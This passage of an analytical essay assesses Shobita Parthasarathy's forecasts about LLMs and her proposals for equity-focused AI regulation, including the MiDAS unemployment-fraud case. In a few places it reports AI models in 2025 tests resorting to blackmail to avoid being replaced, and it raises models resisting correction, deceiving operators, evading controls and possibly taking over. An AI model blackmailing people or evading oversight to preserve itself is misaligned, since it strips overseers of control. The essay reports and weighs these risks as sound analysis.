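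In 2022 the team wrote that only a handful of large technology companies could afford to develop LLMs, and that open alternatives depended on the same companies and investors. This is still true of the strongest models. Anthropic, which the team did not list among the major developers, is now one of the leaders, but with billions of dollars from Amazon and Google.

The forecast failed for models below the very top. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released a freely downloadable model that came close to OpenAI's best public model of the time. DeepSeek said the final training run of the underlying model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips. That September two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, an LLM they had trained on a public supercomputer with openly documented data.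 Apertus is weaker than the leading commercial models, but it is the kind of public project the team thought would be extremely hard to carry out.

Okerlund and colleagues expected LLMs to translate poorly because developers trained them mostly on English and, to a lesser extent, Chinese. They predicted that scientists might try LLMs for translation, but that the results would contain so many errors that "this practice will stop." As a general forecast, this was wrong. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, where professional annotators scored the output, Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best systems for most of the language pairs they judged. Quality is still lower for languages with little digital text, so part of the concern about equity stands. Whether LLMs will also strengthen the dominance of English in science, as the team predicted, is still an open question.

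The team wrongly assumed that a model would be good only at the languages that filled its training data. Large models carry over much of what they learn in one language to others. Studying the team's historical analogies for language and culture, which included cochlear implants and World's Fairs, could not have corrected that assumption.

The forecast that LLMs would transform most occupations and replace only some remains unsettled. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the overall American labor market since ChatGPT's release. But that year Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues, using payroll records, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly.

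Both findings can be true. If LLMs take over routine tasks, an occupation may survive while newcomers who would once have started with those tasks cannot get in. The forecast's analogy does not cover this possibility, since the genetic counselors were already trained when their market changed.

Data centers burden the people who live nearby in many places, but the evidence does not yet establish that this burden falls mainly on the poor. The best-known case in the team's favor is in Memphis, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened a huge data center in 2024 near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The company ran gas turbines there before it had air permits for them. But xAI used an old appliance factory, so the building did not displace a neighborhood as a highway would have. The country's largest concentration of data centers is in Loudoun County,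 Virginia, one of the richest counties in the United States. Companies go where they can get power, land and network connections, which is only sometimes in a poor community.

The prediction about protest has been less accurate. Britain did designate data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and police have arrested objectors at heated local meetings, as in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in December 2025. But American opponents have used ordinary politics far more often, and they have often won. By March 2025 Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, had counted $64 billion in US projects blocked or delayed. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to its demand for water and power. Pipelines were a poor comparison, perhaps because data centers need local zoning approval and have annoyed suburban homeowners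 as well as people with less influence.

### Choosing the right precedent

TAP uses many cases from different fields and keeps adding more until they yield nothing new. This is its answer to the objection that anyone could find a precedent for any conclusion, for example by comparing LLMs to the printing press and public libraries to praise them, or to the spirometer to criticize them. The LLM team included the printing press, and some of its cases led to hopeful forecasts.

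This only partly answers the objection, because of how the team chose its cases. Some were technologies that work like LLMs, such as other systems that process large amounts of data. But the team chose others because they had effects that people already feared from LLMs, such as racial bias or heavy energy use. Because these cases were picked for their harmful effects, they can show how a harm develops and what might stop it, but they offer little evidence of how likely it is. To estimate that likelihood, the team would also need to study technologies that raised similar fears and turned out to be harmless.

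The forecasts also carry no probabilities and rarely any dates. Most are worded with "will" or "expect", so a reader cannot tell a near certainty from a reasonable worry, or work out how often TAP is right. Parthasarathy acknowledged in 2024 that the lack of quantitative data had puzzled some readers, but said most appreciated the clear analysis and recommendations. In TAP's defense, it wants people to act on its warnings, and a warning that works will look like a failed prediction. Even so, rough probabilities would help a legislator decide which of six dangers to deal with first.

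Technologies with no close precedent pose a harder problem. TAP can reply that it doesn't need a close precedent, because it compares parts of a technology and people's responses to them. No older machine wrote essays, but the typewriter had already made it harder to tell who wrote a document, and had led to experts who could find out. Such comparisons work well for anticipating how companies, professions and governments will behave, but less well when the machine's own capabilities are what is new, as the translation forecast showed.

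The same limit applies to whether an AI system might act against its operators' intentions. Okerlund and colleagues considered models that produce hateful text, leak private information or give dangerous advice, and noted that larger models develop abilities nobody planned. They did not consider systems that pursue goals their operators never gave them or that resist correction, though AI researchers had been writing about such systems for years. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models from several companies, working as email agents in fictional firms, sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

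The team used the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to predict that companies would deflect blame, but did not ask what the crashes might suggest about human control of software. The plane's automated software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. This was a partial precedent for losing control, because the software acted against the pilots even though it had no goals of its own.

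## Equity and the regulation of AI

Since ChatGPT made AI an everyday political issue, Parthasarathy has written less about what a particular system will do and more about who decides what companies build. She argues that new technologies tend to hurt people who are already poor, disabled or subject to discrimination, and that the harms add up when the same person faces a biased medical device, a biased hiring program and a police camera. In her view, technical fixes come too late because engineers can correct only the faults somebody has found, while a small and fairly uniform group of companies and funders keeps choosing what to build next.

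She uses "innovation system" to mean the funders, firms, universities, laws and markets that together determine which technologies exist and for whom. She concludes that funding, expertise and regulation all have to change. Disadvantaged people should help choose the problems AI researchers work on, social scientists and historians should count as experts alongside engineers, and regulators should ask how a system will affect people before a company sells it. Otherwise technical fixes will stay "behind the curve," she said in the Ford School's *Prioritizing equity among the great challenges of AI, says Parthasarathy* (2024).

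Facial recognition is a good test of her claim about technical fixes. After Joy Buolamwini and colleagues showed that commercial programs made more mistakes with women and people with darker skin, many companies collected more photographs of both groups and retrained their software. In *Bringing Power In*, Parthasarathy and Katzman describe how a Google contractor collected such photographs by paying homeless Black men in Atlanta a few dollars each to play with a phone that took their pictures, without their informed consent. More accurate software can still be used unfairly, for example to help a city watch the residents of public housing, but a man whom the police would otherwise arrest over a false match has good reason to want the technical fix.

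The argument also depends on the claim that the people now left out would choose better than the experts do. Parthasarathy's reasons for believing this come largely from projects outside AI in which experts misjudged what poor people needed.

### Inclusive innovation and the drive to scale

In an interview with CDT, a digital rights group in Washington, Parthasarathy said she was studying how and why innovation had become a standard answer to poverty. Her cases in India ranged from phone apps to sanitary pads. She published part of this research in 2022 as *How sanitary pads came to save the world* in the journal *Social Studies of Science*.

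Cheap disposable pads appeal to development agencies because factories can mass-produce them and officials can count how many they hand out. But pads help a girl only if she can get new ones every month, change in private and dispose of the used ones. India's National Family Health Survey found that the share of women aged 15 to 24 using "hygienic" protection rose from 58 percent in 2015–16 to 77 percent in 2019–21. This official measure of success includes a judgment about whose methods count. The survey classes pads, tampons and menstrual cups as hygienic but excludes cloth, however carefully it is washed, and about half of these women still used cloth.

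Toilets, the other main subject of her unfinished book, raise a similar problem. India's government built about 100 million household toilets between 2014 and 2019 and then declared its villages free of open defecation. The same health survey found that 19 percent of households still used no toilet, down from 39 percent. Diane Coffey and Dean Spears explained part of the resistance in *Where India Goes* (2017). Many rural families disliked simple pit latrines because someone eventually has to empty them, and caste custom treats that as degrading work for Dalits. An engineer could design a sound latrine without knowing this. Still, the share of households using no toilet fell by about half, which coincided with a crude national program and is a larger drop than most carefully tailored projects achieve.

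Parthasarathy made the general case in her first column for *Science*, "Beware the drive to scale technology." The Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy’s “Expert Voices” column in Science* (2025) quotes her as asking scientists and engineers to treat the drive to scale "with curiosity and skepticism." A technology depends on people's habits and judgment, other machines, laws and even geography, so a design that succeeds in one place may fail in another. She discussed the Indian pads and One Laptop per Child, a program from the MIT Media Lab that supplied computers to children in poor countries. The laptops broke, repairs were difficult, and many children had unreliable electricity. A randomized trial in rural Peru later found no improvement in pupils' mathematics or language.

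Her other example was the pulse oximeter, which estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. She had told its history in *Innovation as a Force for Equity* (Parthasarathy, 2022). Hewlett-Packard tested its 1970s model on people of color and let users calibrate it for each patient. A smaller company then patented a different design, did not test it on a similar range of people, and turned down requests for data on its accuracy. That design became the standard. During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors confirmed that it overestimated oxygen levels in Black patients, who may therefore have gone to the hospital too late.

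She overstated the case when she wrote that racial bias in the device was outside the remit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 2013 the agency had recommended that manufacturers include at least two people with dark skin in their tests, or 15 percent of participants, whichever was more. That test was much too weak, and in January 2025 the FDA proposed a larger one with a wider range of skin tones. So a conventional regulator can learn to look for unequal performance, although in this case it took a pandemic and a public scandal.

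Parthasarathy's 2022 essay, which the Ford School reposted without additions in March 2026 as *Innovation as a force for equity*, is the early form of her argument about AI. She wanted patients and other members of the public to help set research priorities, as women with breast cancer have done on grant panels since the 1990s. She also wanted public money for unglamorous work such as preventing pollution, which no company can patent and sell like a drug. Asthma was one of her examples, because researchers had concentrated on genes and biology while air pollution kept triggering attacks.

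Some of her own examples weaken the case for being suspicious of scale. In 2022 she complained that new hepatitis C drugs cost at least $84,000 per course of treatment, so too few patients got them. The injustice was that an effective, standardized product had not reached enough people. Egypt, by contrast, has treated about four million people, mostly with cheap generic versions, in a program that began in the mid-2010s and later included a national screening campaign. In her January 2026 column, excerpted in the Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science* (2026), she praised India for valuing inventions by people without formal credentials, but also South Korea for its rapid COVID-19 testing. Korea's success depended on national coordination and a very large number of identical tests.

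Parthasarathy could fairly answer that both countries built the surrounding system as well as the product. Egypt negotiated prices and used public clinics, and Korea linked its laboratories to hospitals and disease surveillance. But that answer makes her position narrower than the column's title suggests. People who lack a useful technology usually need more of it, even though scale is a poor substitute for knowing how they will use it.

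### Proposals for funders, universities and regulators

In *Bringing Communities In, Achieving AI for All* (2024), Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman, a doctoral student at Michigan's School of Information, argue that research funders, universities and companies should ask struggling communities what they need from AI and then build it. They also argue that engineers should accept it if a community needs something other than AI.

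They present a project in Pittsburgh as a model. Residents near a factory had complained about its smoke for years but lacked the data that officials wanted. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University came to the residents' meetings, then built a system that combined video of the smokestacks, air and wind readings, and residents' reports of bad smells. After the residents submitted this evidence, the Environmental Protection Agency agreed to review the factory, and within a year the owner announced that the factory would close.

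The residents clearly gained a better way to make their case. It is less clear that they closed the factory, a plant that made coke for steelmaking, because the owner blamed weak demand from the steel industry. Parthasarathy and Katzman concede that this way of working "may be slower and harder to scale." They also acknowledge that such projects are unusual and tend to depend on researchers who are already committed to them, so they propose changes that would make the work more routine:

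- Funders would offer grants for projects that communities lead, and could require applicants to explain how their research would benefit equity.
- Universities would teach the social effects of technology inside core engineering courses, with humanists and social scientists doing the teaching, and accreditation bodies would make this a condition of approval.
- Technology companies would have equity teams that report directly to the chief executive, with secure budgets and protection for whistleblowers.
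- Foundations would pay for civic groups that can check the industry's claims and lobby on behalf of the public.

The word "community" is a weak point in this work. In *Considering “Community”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), a professor at the University of Virginia agreed with much of the paper but asked who belongs to a community, who convenes it and under what conditions. The professor suggested giving a council of students a say in which AI systems their university buys. Communities also disagree internally. Parthasarathy and Katzman mention that STPP helped a Detroit group challenge the city's spending on microphones that detect gunshots. The city council voted 5–4 to expand the system in October 2022, after residents spoke for and against it.

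In *Bringing Power In*, Parthasarathy and Katzman also warn that researchers and officials could overwhelm the same few groups with requests, or invite them only for show. In response, they say participation must be voluntary and paid, and must affect the decision. They do not explain what a regulator should do when two disadvantaged groups want different things.

They also want the government to assess AI systems before they reach the market and to prohibit those that disproportionately harm marginalized communities. Assessors would audit the data and algorithms and study who will use the system and where. They cite New York's review of facial recognition in schools, which preceded the state's ban, as a good example of such an assessment. They warn against weak rules such as New York City's 2021 law on hiring software, which requires annual audits for bias but defines them poorly. Their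 warning has since looked justified, as researchers who checked 391 employers after enforcement began found audit reports from only 18.

They took the idea of impact assessment from the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which is an awkward model for anyone worried about delay. Full federal environmental reviews took four and a half years on average in the 2010s, and critics blamed them for holding up railways and wind farms as well as highways. The law also requires agencies to study environmental damage but not to prevent it. Parthasarathy and Katzman would correct that with prohibitions, but "disproportionately harm" is a loose standard. Speech recognition has worked less well for Black Americans than for white ones, but it also lets many disabled people use a computer. A regulator would have to weigh those effects, and a delay would hurt some of the people the rule is meant to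 protect.

Some critics would wait to regulate AI. In *We don’t know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, Edesess (2026) welcomed a remark by an executive at the Chinese company Alibaba that everyone shares a "common ignorance" about where AI is going. Parthasarathy replies, as in her forecasting work, that companies and governments behave in familiar ways even though the technology may be new. She adds that weak regulation is reducing public trust in technology. As evidence that people in both parties share this concern, she credits the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene with forcing the removal of a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's 2025 budget bill. However, Greene objected to the ban only after voting for the House version of the bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, which is better evidence of concern in both parties than Greene's role.

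### MiDAS and the "sacrifice subjects"

The writer Steve Lerner popularized the phrase "sacrifice zones" for places near heavy industry and military bases where residents, usually poor or people of color, live with the pollution. In *"Sacrifice subjects" and a proposal for people-first technology regulation*, Parthasarathy (2026) extends the idea from places to people. Sacrifice subjects are people systematically harmed when governments and companies pursue technology without adequate regulation.

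Her main case is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state introduced in 2013 to find fraud in unemployment claims. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the records disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and it could treat a missing reply as fraud. The state then demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

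Fraud findings rose fivefold, and the state cut staff. According to Parthasarathy, the system flagged about 40,000 people, some of whom lost their homes. Michigan later reviewed 22,427 cases that the system had decided without human involvement and found that 93 percent of those decisions were wrong.

Victims sued in 2015. The state argued that they had waited too long, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived the case in 2019. In July 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for the violation of their constitutional right to due process, and in October the state agreed to pay $20 million. Parthasarathy's nine years therefore run from the launch of MiDAS to the settlement, and the lawsuit took seven of them. A smaller group shared the money, which would have come to $500 each if divided among all 40,000 people. She also counts $20.5 million from the state legislature. This may be the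 roughly $21 million that Michigan had reported refunding to wrongly accused people by 2017, in which case it was largely the return of what the state had taken.

She uses the case to explain why lawsuits are not enough. She wrote soon after juries in California and New Mexico had found Meta and YouTube liable for injuries to users, when many critics of the industry hoped that litigation would do to technology companies what it had done to tobacco companies. Parthasarathy welcomes such verdicts but calls them "at best, a partial solution." A lawsuit is expensive, starts after the damage and helps only those who can prove a direct injury. Courts also cannot easily deal with harms that accumulate from many sources. For example, a disabled person may depend on a device that its maker stops supporting, and then lose a job because software scored a video interview badly, but no single defendant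 caused all of that disadvantage.

The MiDAS case strongly supports her demand that systems be checked before use. It supports the rest of her argument less directly, because an ordinary accuracy test on a few hundred old claims would have exposed the 93 percent error rate. A broader review would have helped with the unread questionnaires, since anyone who worked with unemployed people could have predicted that many would never see them. But Michigan wanted the savings, and a state keen to cut costs may not examine its own software very hard, so any review would have needed some independence from the agency that bought the system.

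Regulators also have difficulty counting accumulated harm because they normally approve one product at a time. One possible answer comes from environmental law, though Parthasarathy does not mention it in the column. A 2020 law requires New Jersey to consider existing pollution in a poor or minority neighborhood before permitting another major source there. This approach would be harder to apply to people than to places, because job applicants rejected by the same kind of software may live anywhere and never meet.

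Parthasarathy's own model is ANSES, the French agency she advises, which assesses risks from food, pesticides and workplaces. For each question, it gathers outside specialists to review the evidence and advise on safety. Until recently, these specialists dealt only with technical matters. In 2022 ANSES created a social science department, whose staff review research on society and interview the people a decision would affect. ANSES's 2023 opinion on new genomic technologies therefore discussed their social and political consequences as well as their safety. The agency has also invited farmers to discuss how to control bird flu, since the usual method, killing whole flocks, can ruin farmers.

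She mainly takes from ANSES a way of working, in which sociologists and farmers contribute to an official risk assessment before the government acts. She says that the government and private organizations have used the genomics opinion, but names no decision that it changed. Neither example involves AI. She calls the approach new and an experiment, and the evidence supports little more than that.

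### Present risks and more capable systems

"The United States urgently needs to regulate AI," Parthasarathy said in a statement that the Ford School published on September 26, 2026. She cited the risks AI poses today to privacy, civil liberties, equality, health and the environment, among other things. Two weeks earlier Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had urged AI developers to slow the growth of their systems' abilities so that safety work could keep up. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic and Microsoft Researchers Weigh Limits of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon took the same position.

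Amodei's appeal concerned the pace of AI development, while Parthasarathy's concerned damage that existing systems already do. A slowdown would not have helped the people harmed by MiDAS, because they lost money to software far simpler than a current LLM.

She has said little about extinction or loss of control. In *Parthasarathy comments on one year of ChatGPT* (McAlpine and Wadley 2023), she warned against treating AI as "an asteroid coming to destroy us all" or as a magic wand, since people make it and can shape it. In *Bringing Power In*, she and Katzman complained that talk of existential risk had won attention that years of warnings about bias had not. They traced this talk to a March 2023 letter by technology chief executives, but they confused two documents. The March letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, while the leaders of the main AI companies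 signed a separate statement on extinction in May. She does not assess the likelihood of such a disaster in either piece. She does not discuss loss of control in her May 2026 column, nor did she include it among the risks she listed that September.

By November the warnings were hard to dismiss as a distraction. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) reported that the evaluator METR had found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. Kornbluh also quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who saw "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to 12 months.

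Parthasarathy's proposals would catch some of this danger only by luck. Her assessments would happen before a system is sold, but a company can use a powerful model in its own research for months before then, and that is where METR found the acceleration. An assessor looking for discrimination would have no particular reason to test whether a model deceives its operators or evades their controls. People who have suffered from a welfare algorithm know things about it that engineers don't, but they have no similar advantage in judging whether an AI research agent is safe.

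Parthasarathy has not answered this objection directly. Her best reply would be that a government able to inspect AI systems, protect whistleblowers and block a release could use the same powers against both kinds of harm. She could also cite the companies' own conduct. ABC News reported METR's finding in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) less than two months after Amodei's appeal, which suggests that voluntary restraint is a weak substitute for law. This reply supports her general demand for regulation, but the tests she proposes would still need specialists in AI safety and access to models before their release.

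In March 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce and looking to AI to take over some of its work, Parthasarathy told Al Jazeera that using AI to run the government was "a very bad idea." She said government workers have expertise and a nuanced understanding of the issues, whereas AI "does not, in fact, 'understand' anything."

The remark is no longer a good guide to what AI can do. In 2026 AI systems produced new mathematical proofs and did a growing share of the research that improves AI. Someone may still deny that they understand mathematics as a person does, but that is now a claim about the nature of understanding, and employers can no longer use it to predict which expert tasks a machine will fail at.

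The advice about government can apply even if the software works well. Parthasarathy had told CDT years earlier that officials could use algorithms to hide responsibility for their decisions, and they could do this with accurate software too. A person who loses a benefit needs to know why, and needs someone with the authority to reverse a mistake. A better model than MiDAS would have made fewer false accusations, but the people it wrongly accused would still have had to find an official who would listen.
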